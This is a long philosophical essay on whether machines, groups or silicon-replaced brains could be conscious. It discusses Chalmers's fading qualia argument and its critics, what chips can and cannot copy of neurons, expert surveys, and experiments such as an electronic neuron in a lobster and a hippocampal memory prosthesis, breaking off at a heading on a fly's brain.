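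The antheads are a strong argument against any rule that a mind can never contain other minds. The argument from antheads to conscious nations is weaker. Schwitzgebel accepts that a huge download would not be conscious however many bits it moved, so a large number of connections is little evidence of consciousness without the right organisation. Antheads persuade us because they talk and behave as we do, but a country resembles a rabbit only when both are described in very general terms. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given a reason to believe that nations are conscious or a challenge to materialists to explain why they aren't.

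Chalmers suggested one possible explanation to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. A country can do clever things mainly because its people are clever, not because of how they are connected. If a mammoth had only two people inside it, who discussed what it should do next, its intelligence would be theirs, and we would have little reason to credit it with a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel replies that brains also rely on capable subsystems, such as the ones that let a rabbit detect a snake.

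A hamster computer passes Chalmers's test more easily than a nation does. No hamster can add, so the machine's ability to add must come almost entirely from the connections. The philosopher Fred Dretske's objection is more of a problem for it. He thought a conscious being's representations must have their meaning naturally, not because some other conscious being gave it to them. Schwitzgebel answers that Americans are parts of the United States, so the country does not get its meanings from outside. The hamsters are parts of their machine too, but they do not know what its digits mean. That is decided by the keepers, who are not parts of the machine.

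Another reply, Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), offers a different principle for excluding groups. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle may not exclude all real groups, looks ad hoc, and would make a group's experience depend on details of what goes on inside its members. The last objection could apply to any rule that treats hamsters and flaps differently when they do the same job.

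### Parts that work for a living

So far, the hamsters' minds have been either irrelevant to a mind in the machine or an obstacle to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who spent most of his career defending the view that minds are computational, came to think that self-interested parts might help a machine have a mind. He explained the change late in his life, in a review of Terrence Deacon's book *Incomplete Nature* and a talk the same year.

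Dennett compared a chip to a communist economy, because the power supply feeds every transistor whether or not it has done anything useful. In a brain, he thought, neurons have to compete and work for their energy, as people do under capitalism. He suggested that intelligence might depend on this struggle. But programmers can simulate competition. Genetic algorithms, for instance, keep the candidate solutions that do well, discard the rest and produce new candidates from the winners. The transistors still get the same power, but it is unclear why that should affect what the system can learn. Dennett's contrast therefore supports building competition into a machine much more clearly than it supports building the machine from cells.

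The hamsters in the original design work for food, but getting it does not depend on being useful, since a hamster goes hungry whenever the correct output is 0. The linked rats came closer to Dennett's economy, because in one task they got water only if their brain activity was synchronised. Keepers could also change the hamster design so that the animals' appetites help the machine to learn, by feeding those in gates that had helped to produce a right answer.

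In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2022), the computer scientist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin see living bodies as made of such active parts at every level. A cell uses its neighbours in whatever way helps it, and the tissue around it and the molecules inside it do much the same. They call these parts "hackers" because each exploits what the others are doing for its own ends. They compare this view to what they call the agential-matter lens, on which a material can have goals that an engineer has to work with.

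One consequence is *polycomputing*, in which matter does several computations in the same place at the same time. A spider's web, for example, catches prey and also acts as a sensor for sound. Polycomputing does not require life. Bongard and colleagues have used vibrations to make a granular material carry out several logical operations at once. But Bongard and Levin distinguish between materials that passively accept the computations people impose on them and an animal's body, which can take over some of the nervous system's work through evolution or learning.

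A hamster that gives up after too many closed doors is a faulty part in the original gate, but it has learned something true about its surroundings. A different machine could use that learning by letting hamsters choose among many tunnels and return to the ones where they had found food, while the keepers put the food wherever a useful answer had come out. Over time, the animals' habits would store a solution that nobody had written down. The hamsters' goals, which interfere with the program in the original gate, would help this machine find its answers.

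This gives the hamsters' wants a role in the machine's cognitive capacities but does not show that the machine has experience. Liver cells also regulate themselves and exploit their neighbours, and few people think a liver feels anything. Bongard and Levin say that something counts as a computer to the extent that describing it as one helps an observer predict and control it, but they offer no test for whether it feels anything.

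Searle asked who the brain's user could be if computation needs one. Their account suggests an answer. They say that the parts of a living system interpret one another, so the system needs no outside user. However, if a cell interprets a signal just by responding to it in a useful way, then the next gate on a chip may interpret a voltage too. If interpreting takes a mind, few cells can do it. Hamsters may be able to, but they interpret the bell as a sign of food, not as part of an addition.

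### Whose suffering counts

A hamster computer would be bad for its hamsters. The keepers would have to leave them hungry so that they ran, shut doors to block them, and replace them when they died. If hamsters can suffer, this treatment matters morally however simple the computation is, and it matters just as much whether or not the machine has a mind. The moral question is different for cultured neurons, because the parts are single cells and any suffering would probably belong to the culture as a whole.

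The evidence about the hamsters is also separate from the evidence about the machine. If the keepers disconnected every lever, the program would stop but the hamsters would be as sentient as before. If they replaced the hamsters with flaps, the hamsters' feelings would be gone but the program could still run. A machine that printed "I am content" would print it with hamsters or with flaps, so the message wouldn't be evidence about the animals, nor would a hamster's squeal be evidence about the machine.

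If the machine had a mind, its interests could conflict with the hamsters'. Letting the hamsters go would be good for them but might end the machine's existence. Schwitzgebel asks whether conscious groups would have rights and says he does not know, but the keepers would not need an answer to decide whether to starve the hamsters.

Of the views discussed here, only IIT's exclusion rule implies that a mind in the machine would change what the hamsters feel. If the machine had the higher Φ, the hamsters would have no experiences, and the keepers could claim that connecting them more tightly had anaesthetised them. Relying on this would be reckless, because the hamsters would still cower and squeal, and their brains could be working just as they do in animals we believe are in pain.

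## Whether a chip could copy everything in a neuron that matters

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagined replacing the neurons in a human brain with silicon chips, one at a time. He argued that the resulting silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original. Some critics reject his reasoning, and others doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does.

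### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers defends a principle he calls *organisational invariance*, which says that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. As in his account of implementation, a system's organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. The principle requires describing this pattern in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that describing a brain neuron by neuron is probably enough.

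His argument starts by supposing that the principle is false:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would.
3. The organisation would stay the same throughout, so the person's behaviour and judgements would too.
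4. Experience would therefore have to vanish suddenly at one replacement or fade over many without the person noticing.
5. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If it faded unnoticed, a rational and attentive person would be badly wrong about their own experience.
7. Both outcomes are implausible, so the duplicate probably has experience after all.

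The first chip would need sensors to detect electrical and chemical signals from its neighbours, and a way to produce such signals in return. Once chips had replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection could join them. By the end, no biological process in the brain would have an essential role.

Chalmers calls a person halfway through the process Joe. At a basketball game, the original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. If experience fades, Joe might see only dull pink and feel a slight twinge. But Joe still complains about the headache and judges that the colours are vivid. He can also tell apart every shade that the original person could, unlike someone falling asleep, whose abilities fade along with their experience.

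Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. His argument concerns what is plausible under the actual laws of nature, and he accepts that it is logically possible for experience to fade unnoticed.

The same steps would apply to other replacements. Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, and then a single person doing all their jobs using written records, much like the man in Searle's room. Hamsters could replace neurons only if they responded fast enough. A hamster that took ten seconds to respond would disrupt the neurons around it, so the organisation would change at the first replacement.

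Chalmers adds a second argument, *dancing qualia*, against the possibility that the silicon brain has experiences of a different kind, such as blue where the person sees red. If chips replace the neurons in ten equal stages, at least one stage must change the experience noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. Surgeons could install the chips for that stage as a backup, with a switch between them and the original neurons. Flipping the switch would make the person's experience jump between two colours, but the person would notice nothing. Chalmers originally thought this argument was stronger than fading qualia. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports that Chalmers now prefers fading qualia.

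### Where the critics disagree

Searle accepted that experience might shrink as chips replaced neurons, but denied that the person's judgements would stay the same. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice saying that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to correspond to something in his brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, so the horror would have to correspond to something in the chips, which Searle would be unlikely to accept. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what happens in the brain.

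Block thinks that Joe is malfunctioning, because Joe's introspection gives completely false results. Chalmers can say that Joe is working normally only if normal working depends on organisation alone, which is part of what he is trying to show. Block also favours theories on which healthy people's introspection can fail to match their experience. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for instance, holds that local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, even if it does not reach the systems that produce reports.

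Block's objection weakens the argument considerably. Chalmers relies on the fact that rational people are usually right about their experiences, but everyone we have observed has had a brain made of neurons. Anyone who doubts that the silicon duplicate is conscious already thinks it can claim to see red when it sees nothing. Joe makes the same claim through the same steps, so it would be odd to trust him completely.

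Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez object to the claim that experience could not vanish suddenly. Mogensen describes their example, in which *H* is the vividness of a person's experience and *L* depends on how many neurons are active:

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

When *L* is 0, vividness can stay steady at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, the steady level falls to about 0.71. Below −0.25, the only steady level is 0, so losing one more neuron would end the experience. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that experience obeys an equation like this. Vividness would also pass through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it fell, so the person would still have a period of faded experience without noticing it.

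### Mogensen's reply from vagueness and holism

Mogensen denies that experience would have to either fade or vanish, and offers the analogy of a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze statue stands on the pedestal. But there is never a bronze statue of anyone else, and the statue's features stay just as clear.

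If an experience is a pattern of brain activity, then as chips replace Joe's neurons, the overall pattern could stay the same while it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. Halfway through, it would be indeterminate whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he definitely wouldn't have a fainter one. So at no point would Joe be definitely conscious and wrong about his experience, and no single replacement would clearly end it.

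This requires experience to have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept. Mogensen points out that what counts as brain activity is vague, so someone who identifies experience with brain activity has no reason to expect a sharp boundary. The gradual evolution of animals from single cells also suggests borderline cases.

Mogensen offers a different comparison for philosophers who think that every vague term has a sharp boundary that we cannot locate. If someone keeps rewriting a sentence about bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright. At some point there is no sentence left to describe them. An experience might likewise present the world as vividly as ever until its physical basis had deteriorated too far to present anything.

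A difficulty arises if surgeons replace all the neurons for vision before touching any others. Joe would then seem likely to hear the crowd as before but see nothing, and if he failed to notice, Chalmers's argument would work again. Mogensen avoids this with *neural holism*, the view that activity in one group of neurons contributes to experience only as part of a pattern of activity across the brain. On this view, the neurons for hearing cannot produce an experience of sound by themselves, so Joe both sees and hears if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and does neither if it doesn't. People who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex can still hear because their brains have a complete pattern of their own that lacks visual information.

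Holism would explain why the sights and sounds of a moment belong to one experience, and Chalmers himself accepts a version of it. Local theories such as Lamme's, which some people prefer to holism, also cast doubt on the reliability of introspection. Mogensen therefore shows that someone who believes experience is a biological process can reasonably resist the fading qualia argument. But the reply has the strange result that whether Joe's headache hurts would be unsettled, for the same reason that it is unsettled whether a half-gold statue is bronze, even though the headache distracts him as much as ever.

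### Could a chip have the same function?

Even if the argument were flawless, it would not settle whether silicon can support a mind. Chalmers's principle concerns systems with the same organisation as a brain. If no chip could reproduce what a neuron does, he says, the principle would still be true, but we could conclude nothing about silicon from it.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material makes no sense. One system can work more or less like another, but a chip might respond a millisecond late or release a few too many ions, and any such difference is a difference in function. These differences would add up as billions of neurons were replaced. If experience also changed, it would change along with function, whereas in Chalmers's puzzling case experience changes while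 function stays the same.

Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a chip needs only to give a response that the neuron might have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change every time they are used, so small differences have lasting effects that compound. That is true, but a few stray molecules in an ordinary brain would also have lasting effects, and nobody thinks they endanger the mind. The important question is whether the chips would make the brain do something that a healthy brain would not. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his argument does not settle this. It removes a reason for thinking that biological details cannot matter, but researchers still have to find out which ones do.

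Godfrey-Smith credits much of his view to the philosopher Rosa Cao. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the more a part has to do, the fewer materials can do it. Putnam was confident that very different physical systems could share a mental state at a time when people thought of neurons mainly as sources of all-or-nothing electrical signals. Neuroscientists have since found many other activities in the brain that seem to matter.

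#### Diffusing chemicals

Some of the brain's chemical signals spread beyond synapses through the fluid around cells and affect any cell with the right receptors. Others pass directly between neighbouring cells through channels called gap junctions. Block says both processes might be difficult or impossible for a small chip to imitate at the right speed.

Diffusing chemicals affect cognition. Adenosine, for example, builds up between brain cells while a person is awake and makes them sleepy, and caffeine keeps people alert by blocking adenosine receptors. Learning also depends on chemical changes at synapses. Chirimuuta points out in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that artificial neural networks leave out this chemistry and learn at very different rates from animals. She also cites Cao's evidence that every neuron has a set of chemical sensors and that glia, brain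 cells that do not fire electrical impulses, take part in the signalling.

A chip surrounded by living neurons would have to detect and release real molecules. In an all-silicon brain, a program could keep track of concentrations as numbers. It could divide the space between cells into small cubes and repeatedly update the concentration *c* in each:

new *c* = old *c* + *k* × (average *c* of neighbouring cubes − old *c*)

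Here *k* depends on how fast the chemical spreads. With cubes a thousandth of a millimetre across, one cubic millimetre of brain would need a billion numbers for each chemical, and a whole human brain about 10¹⁵.

A program that models a chemical's diffusion doesn't make anything diffuse, but it could still reproduce the chemical's effects on artificial neurons, including when each one responds and how strongly. Whether that is enough depends on whether experience requires the molecules themselves or only their effects.

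#### Electric fields between cells

A neuron can affect nearby cells without a synapse. When ions flow into and out of it, they change the voltage in the surrounding fluid, which slightly changes the voltage across the other cells' membranes. The effect of one neuron is tiny, but when many are active in rhythm, electrodes on the scalp can detect the resulting waves.

In 2011, the neuroscientist Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak electric fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage across the neurons' membranes by less than half a millivolt, but spikes tended to synchronize with slow rhythms in the field. The experiment shows that fields can affect the timing of spikes, but not how much the brain's own fields contribute to thought.

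Godfrey-Smith is mainly interested in the brain's large-scale rhythms. He describes experiments on fruit flies from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Bruno van Swinderen. When a shape moved across a fly's field of view, brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles a second changed according to whether the shape was associated with a reward, and it was much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the large object, and its flicker rate showed up most in their brain activity. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in the brain to make the small object attractive, flies became more likely to attend to it, and their faster brain rhythm synchronised with its flicker.

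Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on these diffuse rhythms combined with precise signals between particular neurons. This conjecture would help explain why a single moment of experience can include sights, bodily feelings and a mood that all affect one another. The experiments show that the rhythms accompany attention, but ordinary signalling at synapses might produce both. Block has also asked why flickering electric lights have no obvious effects on experience if brain rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith concedes that this is a good question.

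A program can calculate the brain's electric fields and adjust each simulated neuron to match, but to reproduce the fields, engineers would need components that affect one another through a shared field. Designers of ordinary chips try to prevent such interference because it can corrupt digital signals. Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine with the right kind of large-scale activity may be possible and might not have to be alive, but it would need different hardware from present computers.

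#### Continuous timing

Neurons can fire at any moment, whereas most chips change state only when a clock ticks. Small differences in timing can affect learning. Many synapses tend to strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and to weaken if it fires just afterwards.

A chip that updates in discrete steps can still capture millisecond differences in spike timing. If it updated each artificial neuron every microsecond, a thousandth of a millisecond, its timing errors would be much smaller than a real neuron's, since even the most precise spikes in Mainen and Sejnowski's experiments varied by about a millisecond. Engineers can also build analogue silicon circuits whose voltages change continuously, so continuous timing isn't unique to living tissue.

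If brains are chaotic, even microscopic errors in a copy will grow, but the copy only needs to behave in a way that such a brain could have. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) add that critics who think continuity matters for experience would have to say which features of experience depend on the exact course of brain activity, and then test that prediction.

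#### Energy use

Neurons and chips both stop working without energy, so this need alone does not distinguish them. Neurons need a constant supply to restore the ions that move during signalling, and a person loses consciousness within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain. Chirimuuta's argument is about how efficiently brains use energy. She cites an estimate of 17 watts for a human brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, roughly 120,000 times as much.

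She calls what a system can do *practically medium independent* if it meets two conditions:

- People could feasibly implement a formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material.
- The description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do.

An old mechanical calculating device meets both conditions, because a rigid plastic disc could replace its metal one. Chirimuuta thinks that no description of the brain meets both. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run but leave out too much. A description of every relevant molecule might leave nothing out, but no computer could run it at the scale of a brain.

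She supports this with an argument about evolution, using the example of a person who signals by moving one arm. An arm that can be only up or down conveys one bit per position, but if observers can distinguish 32 angles, each position conveys five bits (2⁵ = 32). The richer code depends on how an arm moves, so the signaller could not transfer it to a candle or a flag. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so evolution would have favoured nervous systems that exploited whatever properties their cells already had. Most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions, which need little energy. Neurons use spikes, which need more, where signals must travel far or arrive at precise times. A system that exploits so many details of its material will be hard to copy in a different one.

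The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that computations are formal patterns by definition, so the brain's computations could in principle occur in another material. Chirimuuta answers that neuroscientists make their models by leaving details out, so a successful model does not show that the brain itself implements a formal system. Even if it does, she says, the possibility of running its computations in another material is of little use if that would need a data centre the size of Asia.

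Chirimuuta gives a good reason to expect that copying a brain will take a lot of resources. She acknowledges that how much detail a copy needs is still an open question, and one greatly simplified model of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Cells also had to evolve ways to protect signals against noise, so they may be insensitive to some of their own details. Her conclusion is mainly about what engineers can build with realistic resources. If they built a working copy of a brain and it used 2 megawatts, its power use would be no reason to doubt that it had experiences.

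#### Processes that do not separate into levels

The properties discussed so far also affect one another. A spike releases chemicals, the chemicals change which genes a cell uses, and those genes affect how easily the cell fires next time. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that computation in the brain cannot be separated into levels the way computer science separates a program from its hardware. A programmer can ignore transistors because of signal restoration, but in their view no comparable level in the brain can be described without the processes above and below it.

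If Milinkovic and Aru are right, engineers could not copy a brain by finding its program and discarding the rest, but they could still try to copy several levels at once, including the effects of each on the others. This would make the copy much more complicated, but a process that is too entangled to simplify can still be possible to reproduce. Their view also allows the mind to be computational, as long as the computation is the kind brains perform.

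### Role and realiser

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a chip that affected its neighbours exactly as a neuron does. Block thinks experience might still be missing. He distinguishes the *role* of a mental state from its *realiser*. The role of pain is what it does, such as responding to injury and making an animal protect itself, and the realiser is whatever physical state does this in a particular system. A brass key and a steel key can open the same door, but only the steel one will stick to a magnet. Functionalists think any state that fills the role of pain is pain, but Block suspects that pain might depend on the realiser, as sticking to a magnet depends on the metal.

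Block suggests that the physical basis of experience might be the constant alternation between electrical signals inside neurons and chemical signals between them. Godfrey-Smith replies that complex nervous systems may have this feature for practical reasons, since a brain that relied only on diffusing chemicals would be slow, and one with only electrical connections would struggle to rewire itself through learning. He does not see why the alternation would explain experience. The same objection applies to most proposals about the physical basis of experience, but Block still needs a reason to choose this feature over the many others that neurons share.

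We cannot tell by introspection which matters, pain's causal role or the physical state that fills that role (its realiser). The two have occurred together in every person who has ever noticed a pain. Noticing a pain is also one of its effects, and a different realiser with the same role would produce the same effects, including the thought "this hurts".

Chalmers says that surgeons could in principle install his switch in his own head, and that he already knows he would report that the red looked the same throughout. He thinks this would strengthen his belief that experience depends on organisation, though it would not prove it. But because the switch leaves his organisation unchanged, he would give the same report whether or not his experience changed, so the experiment could not provide evidence for either side.

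Klatzmann and Doerig use this to divide biological naturalism into two types. On *Type A* views, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack experience because it is not biological. On *Type B* views, living things have experience because they can process information in ways that other systems cannot. These types closely match the two groups of biological naturalists that Schwitzgebel distinguishes.

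Klatzmann and Doerig argue that Type A is untestable. Scientists study consciousness by comparing what people report, or how they behave, under different conditions, and Type A predicts no difference in reports or behavior. On this view, a blind patient who reported seeing flashes from an electrical implant in the visual cortex might have seen nothing, and no experiment could show whether the patient had seen them.

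They are right that such experiments could not support Type A. But identical reports cannot count against it either, so the functionalist's claim that the silicon brain really feels pain also goes beyond the evidence. The functionalist can say that it is simpler to assume that similar reports have similar causes. That preference is reasonable and gives some support to the functionalist view of a perfect copy, but much less than an experimental result would.

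### Looking for a decisive biological property

Type B can be tested. Klatzmann and Doerig say its supporters must find a property that only living systems can have and show that experience depends on it. The property should be present when people are conscious and absent when they are not, or differ between stimuli people see and stimuli they miss.

Nobody has yet shown that any one feature of the brain both matters to experience and cannot be copied by a machine. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way a neuron's branches combine their inputs, for example, but a machine might be able to combine inputs in the same way. The brain's chemistry looks extremely hard to copy in full, but nobody has shown that the parts a machine could not copy matter to experience. Of the candidates above, large-scale rhythms have the best evidence of a connection with experience, since they change with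 attention, sleep and anaesthesia, but Godfrey-Smith himself thinks that an artificial system might have them.

Klatzmann and Doerig therefore propose using biology as a guide. Researchers would study living brains to find which kinds of processing matter, then ask which machines could do them. This is a sensible way to organise research, and both sides could accept it. If only living tissue could carry out the required processing, computational functionalism and biological naturalism would both be right. But the proposal assumes that the answer lies in processing, and a supporter of Type A would say that this leaves out the most important possibility.

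A connection between experience and biology might also fail to settle whether machines can have experiences. In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, the philosopher Bradford Saad looked for a claim about biology that would determine whether conscious AI is possible, and found that most of the usual ones would not. For instance, if experience requires life, engineers might be able to build something artificial that is alive, and if it doesn't, computers might still lack something else that experience requires.

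Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jeremy Pober argue from the likelihood of alien life. The universe is so large that it probably contains many species that behave in ways as sophisticated as ours, and their biology probably differs from ours. If only creatures with our biology had experience, we would be extraordinarily lucky to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should not assume that we are special in this way, just as astronomers do not assume that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

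Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument makes it unlikely that experience depends on a local detail, such as one particular transmitter. A sceptic can object that the argument treats sophisticated behaviour as a sign of experience before we know what experience requires. It also supports the case for chips less than it might seem to, because the aliens are presumably alive and evolved their abilities for their own survival. Schwitzgebel and Pober give less weight to the behaviour of machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, much as Block discounted the copied winces of his China-brain.

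In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of the disagreement is about how much detail matters. They distinguish five levels of description, starting with outward behaviour and computation and ending with the whole organism in its surroundings. On their account, a claim that experience needs a certain material is a claim about which materials can have the organisation described at one or more of these levels. Their estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on which level they treated as decisive and how they interpreted the evidence. They warn that these figures illustrate the effect of different assumptions and do not measure the real probability.

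### What experts think

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems that can have subjective experience. The median estimate of the probability that such minds are possible in principle was 90 per cent, the mean was 86 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. The median probability that anyone will ever create one was 73 per cent. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience.

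The small sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad recruited many of them through research groups and professional contacts, and warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented. Some respondents cited the gradual replacement of neurons as a reason for their answers, so the survey partly reflects how persuasive they find Chalmers's argument and is not separate evidence for its conclusion.

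Philosophers in general seem less confident. David Bourget and Chalmers ran the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. About 39 per cent of those who answered its question on future AI systems accepted or leaned towards the view that some will be conscious. About 3 per cent took that view of AI systems that existed at the time.

The two surveys measured different things, so the gap between 90 and 39 per cent makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Caviola and Saad asked each person for a probability that digital minds are possible, while the PhilPapers figure is the share of philosophers who favoured a view about what future systems will be like. A philosopher could think a conscious computer is possible but doubt that anyone will build one.

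## What chips, hybrid circuits and cultured neurons have reproduced so far

Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time. Nobody has done this, but physiologists have replaced one neuron in a lobster, and other researchers have used a chip to bridge a damaged connection in rats' brains, modelled the wiring of a fly's whole brain, and connected living human neurons to video games.

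### An electronic neuron in a lobster

Muscles in one chamber of a spiny lobster's stomach squeeze and relax rhythmically to pass on shredded food. Fourteen neurons set the rhythm, and biologists had already mapped the connections between them. Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, report that their group recorded many of these neurons in isolation from the rest of the circuit. Each neuron's voltage looked complicated, but three or four variables were usually enough to describe it.

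The group therefore built an electronic neuron that follows just three equations, a version of what is known as the Hindmarsh–Rose model. Its general form is

d*x*/d*t* = *y* + *bx*² − *ax*³ − *z* + *I*

d*y*/d*t* = *c* − *dx*² − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *r*[*s*(*x* − *x*₀) − *z*]

Here *x* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *y* represents fast currents, *z* a slow current and *I* the input. The other letters are constants. Because *r* is small, *z* changes slowly. It rises while the neuron is firing, and because the first equation subtracts *z*, the firing eventually stops. Then *z* falls and another burst begins. The parts came from Radio Shack and cost $7.50, according to UCSD, the group's university.

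In spring 1999, the researchers deliberately damaged one of the lobster's neurons. The remaining cells fired too irregularly to drive the muscles properly. When they connected the electronic neuron in place of the damaged one, the normal rhythm returned. *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000) reports the result.

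In this circuit a crude duplicate of a neuron was good enough, though Godfrey-Smith is right that a chip could never be an exact functional duplicate. The living neurons are themselves erratic. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (Selverston, 2000) found that one of them behaves chaotically when isolated, so the regular rhythm must come largely from the way the cells act on one another. The replacement can also be digital. *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues, 1992) had already described a digital processor that ran model neurons in real time and connected them to a living network.

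The electronic neuron imitates only the electrical activity of the cell body. It has no chemistry, and its constants stay at the values the experimenters set. *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit* suggests why that could matter. Prinz and Marder added an extra model neuron to the same lobster circuit, which slowed the rhythm, but over the next few hours the living neurons sped up again. An engineer could write a fourth equation for this kind of slow adjustment, but would first have to know about it, and a short recording would not reveal it.

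The experiment reproduced a rhythm. Even if lobsters have experiences, there is little reason to think that these fourteen neurons produce them, so replacing one does not help answer whether semiconductors can reproduce experience.

#### Artificial neurons that match biological signals

Ordinary chips work at around one volt, roughly ten times the voltage of a neuron's spike, so they usually need extra circuitry to exchange signals with cells. Some engineers have tried to remove this mismatch with *memristors*, components whose resistance depends on the current that has recently passed through them. In one type, silver ions form a thin conducting thread through an insulating layer when the voltage is high enough, and the thread breaks up when the voltage drops. This resembles a neuron reaching its threshold, firing and resetting.

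*Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (2020) describes a device of this kind that uses protein nanowires, grown by bacteria, to work at the voltage of a biological spike. A year later, *Self-sustained green neuromorphic interfaces* reported that 117 such devices switched at an average of 65 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 14 millivolts. In 2025, engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron whose spikes matched a real neuron's in size, energy and timing. Chemicals in the surrounding fluid could also alter its firing, and the engineers connected it to living cells. A review published the same year, *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing*, describes another artificial neuron that recovers within a millisecond and uses about 10 femtojoules each time it fires.

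The response to chemicals is the most interesting of these results, because critics of neuron replacement often argue that chips would miss the brain's diffusing chemicals. But the devices respond to only a few substances, while a neuron responds to many and also makes and releases its own. So far, engineers have matched the signals of single cells, which does not reproduce a cognitive capacity.

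### A prosthesis for memory

People and other mammals need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to form new memories. One of its regions, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1. Since the early 2000s, a group including Theodore Berger, Dong Song and Robert Hampson has been developing a device to take over this signaling when the tissue cannot do it.

The device records spikes in CA3 and predicts what CA1 would do in response. For each CA1 neuron, it adds up

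*w* = *u* + *a* + *ε*,

where *u* is the combined effect of recent spikes from CA3, *a* is the after-effect of the neuron's own last spikes, and *ε* is random noise. If *w* reaches a threshold, the model predicts a spike, and an electrode delivers a pulse at that moment. The researchers fit *u* and *a* to recordings from the animal or patient, so the model describes what the tissue does without describing how its molecules do it.

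*Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, describes a test in which researchers used a chemical to damage the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats. The rats were shown one of two options and, after a delay, had to pick the other. They succeeded less than half the time without the chip and over 90 per cent of the time with it. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers took firing patterns from trained rats and delivered them to untrained ones, whose memory performance also improved. This suggests that a pattern from one brain can be at least partly useful in another, though it might have worked by strengthening memory in general.

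Hampson and colleagues reported the first human results in 2018. Their patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The researchers recorded each patient's activity during a picture-memory task and used the model to identify which patterns went with successful remembering. When they played these patterns back while the patient looked at new pictures, memory improved by roughly a third. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that the modelled patterns worked significantly better than a control of random stimulation at the same strength and frequency.

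Later results have been more mixed. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024) tested fixed stimulation patterns meant to help patients remember particular kinds of image. Memory performance changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in about 15 per cent and worsening in about 8 per cent.

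The rat chip replaced a connection that no longer worked, which is evidence that silicon can carry out one step in forming a memory. The human device has so far boosted a hippocampus that still works at least partly. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, from the same research programme, acknowledges that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output. Another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

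Patients' reports of remembering a picture are little evidence about whether silicon can support experience, because the device replaces at most one link and billions of living neurons do everything else. If a patient vividly remembers a picture, experience has survived a small electronic bypass. Almost everyone in the debate over fading qualia already expected that, including those who think experience would be gone by the time the whole brain was silicon.

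### Emulating a fly's brain

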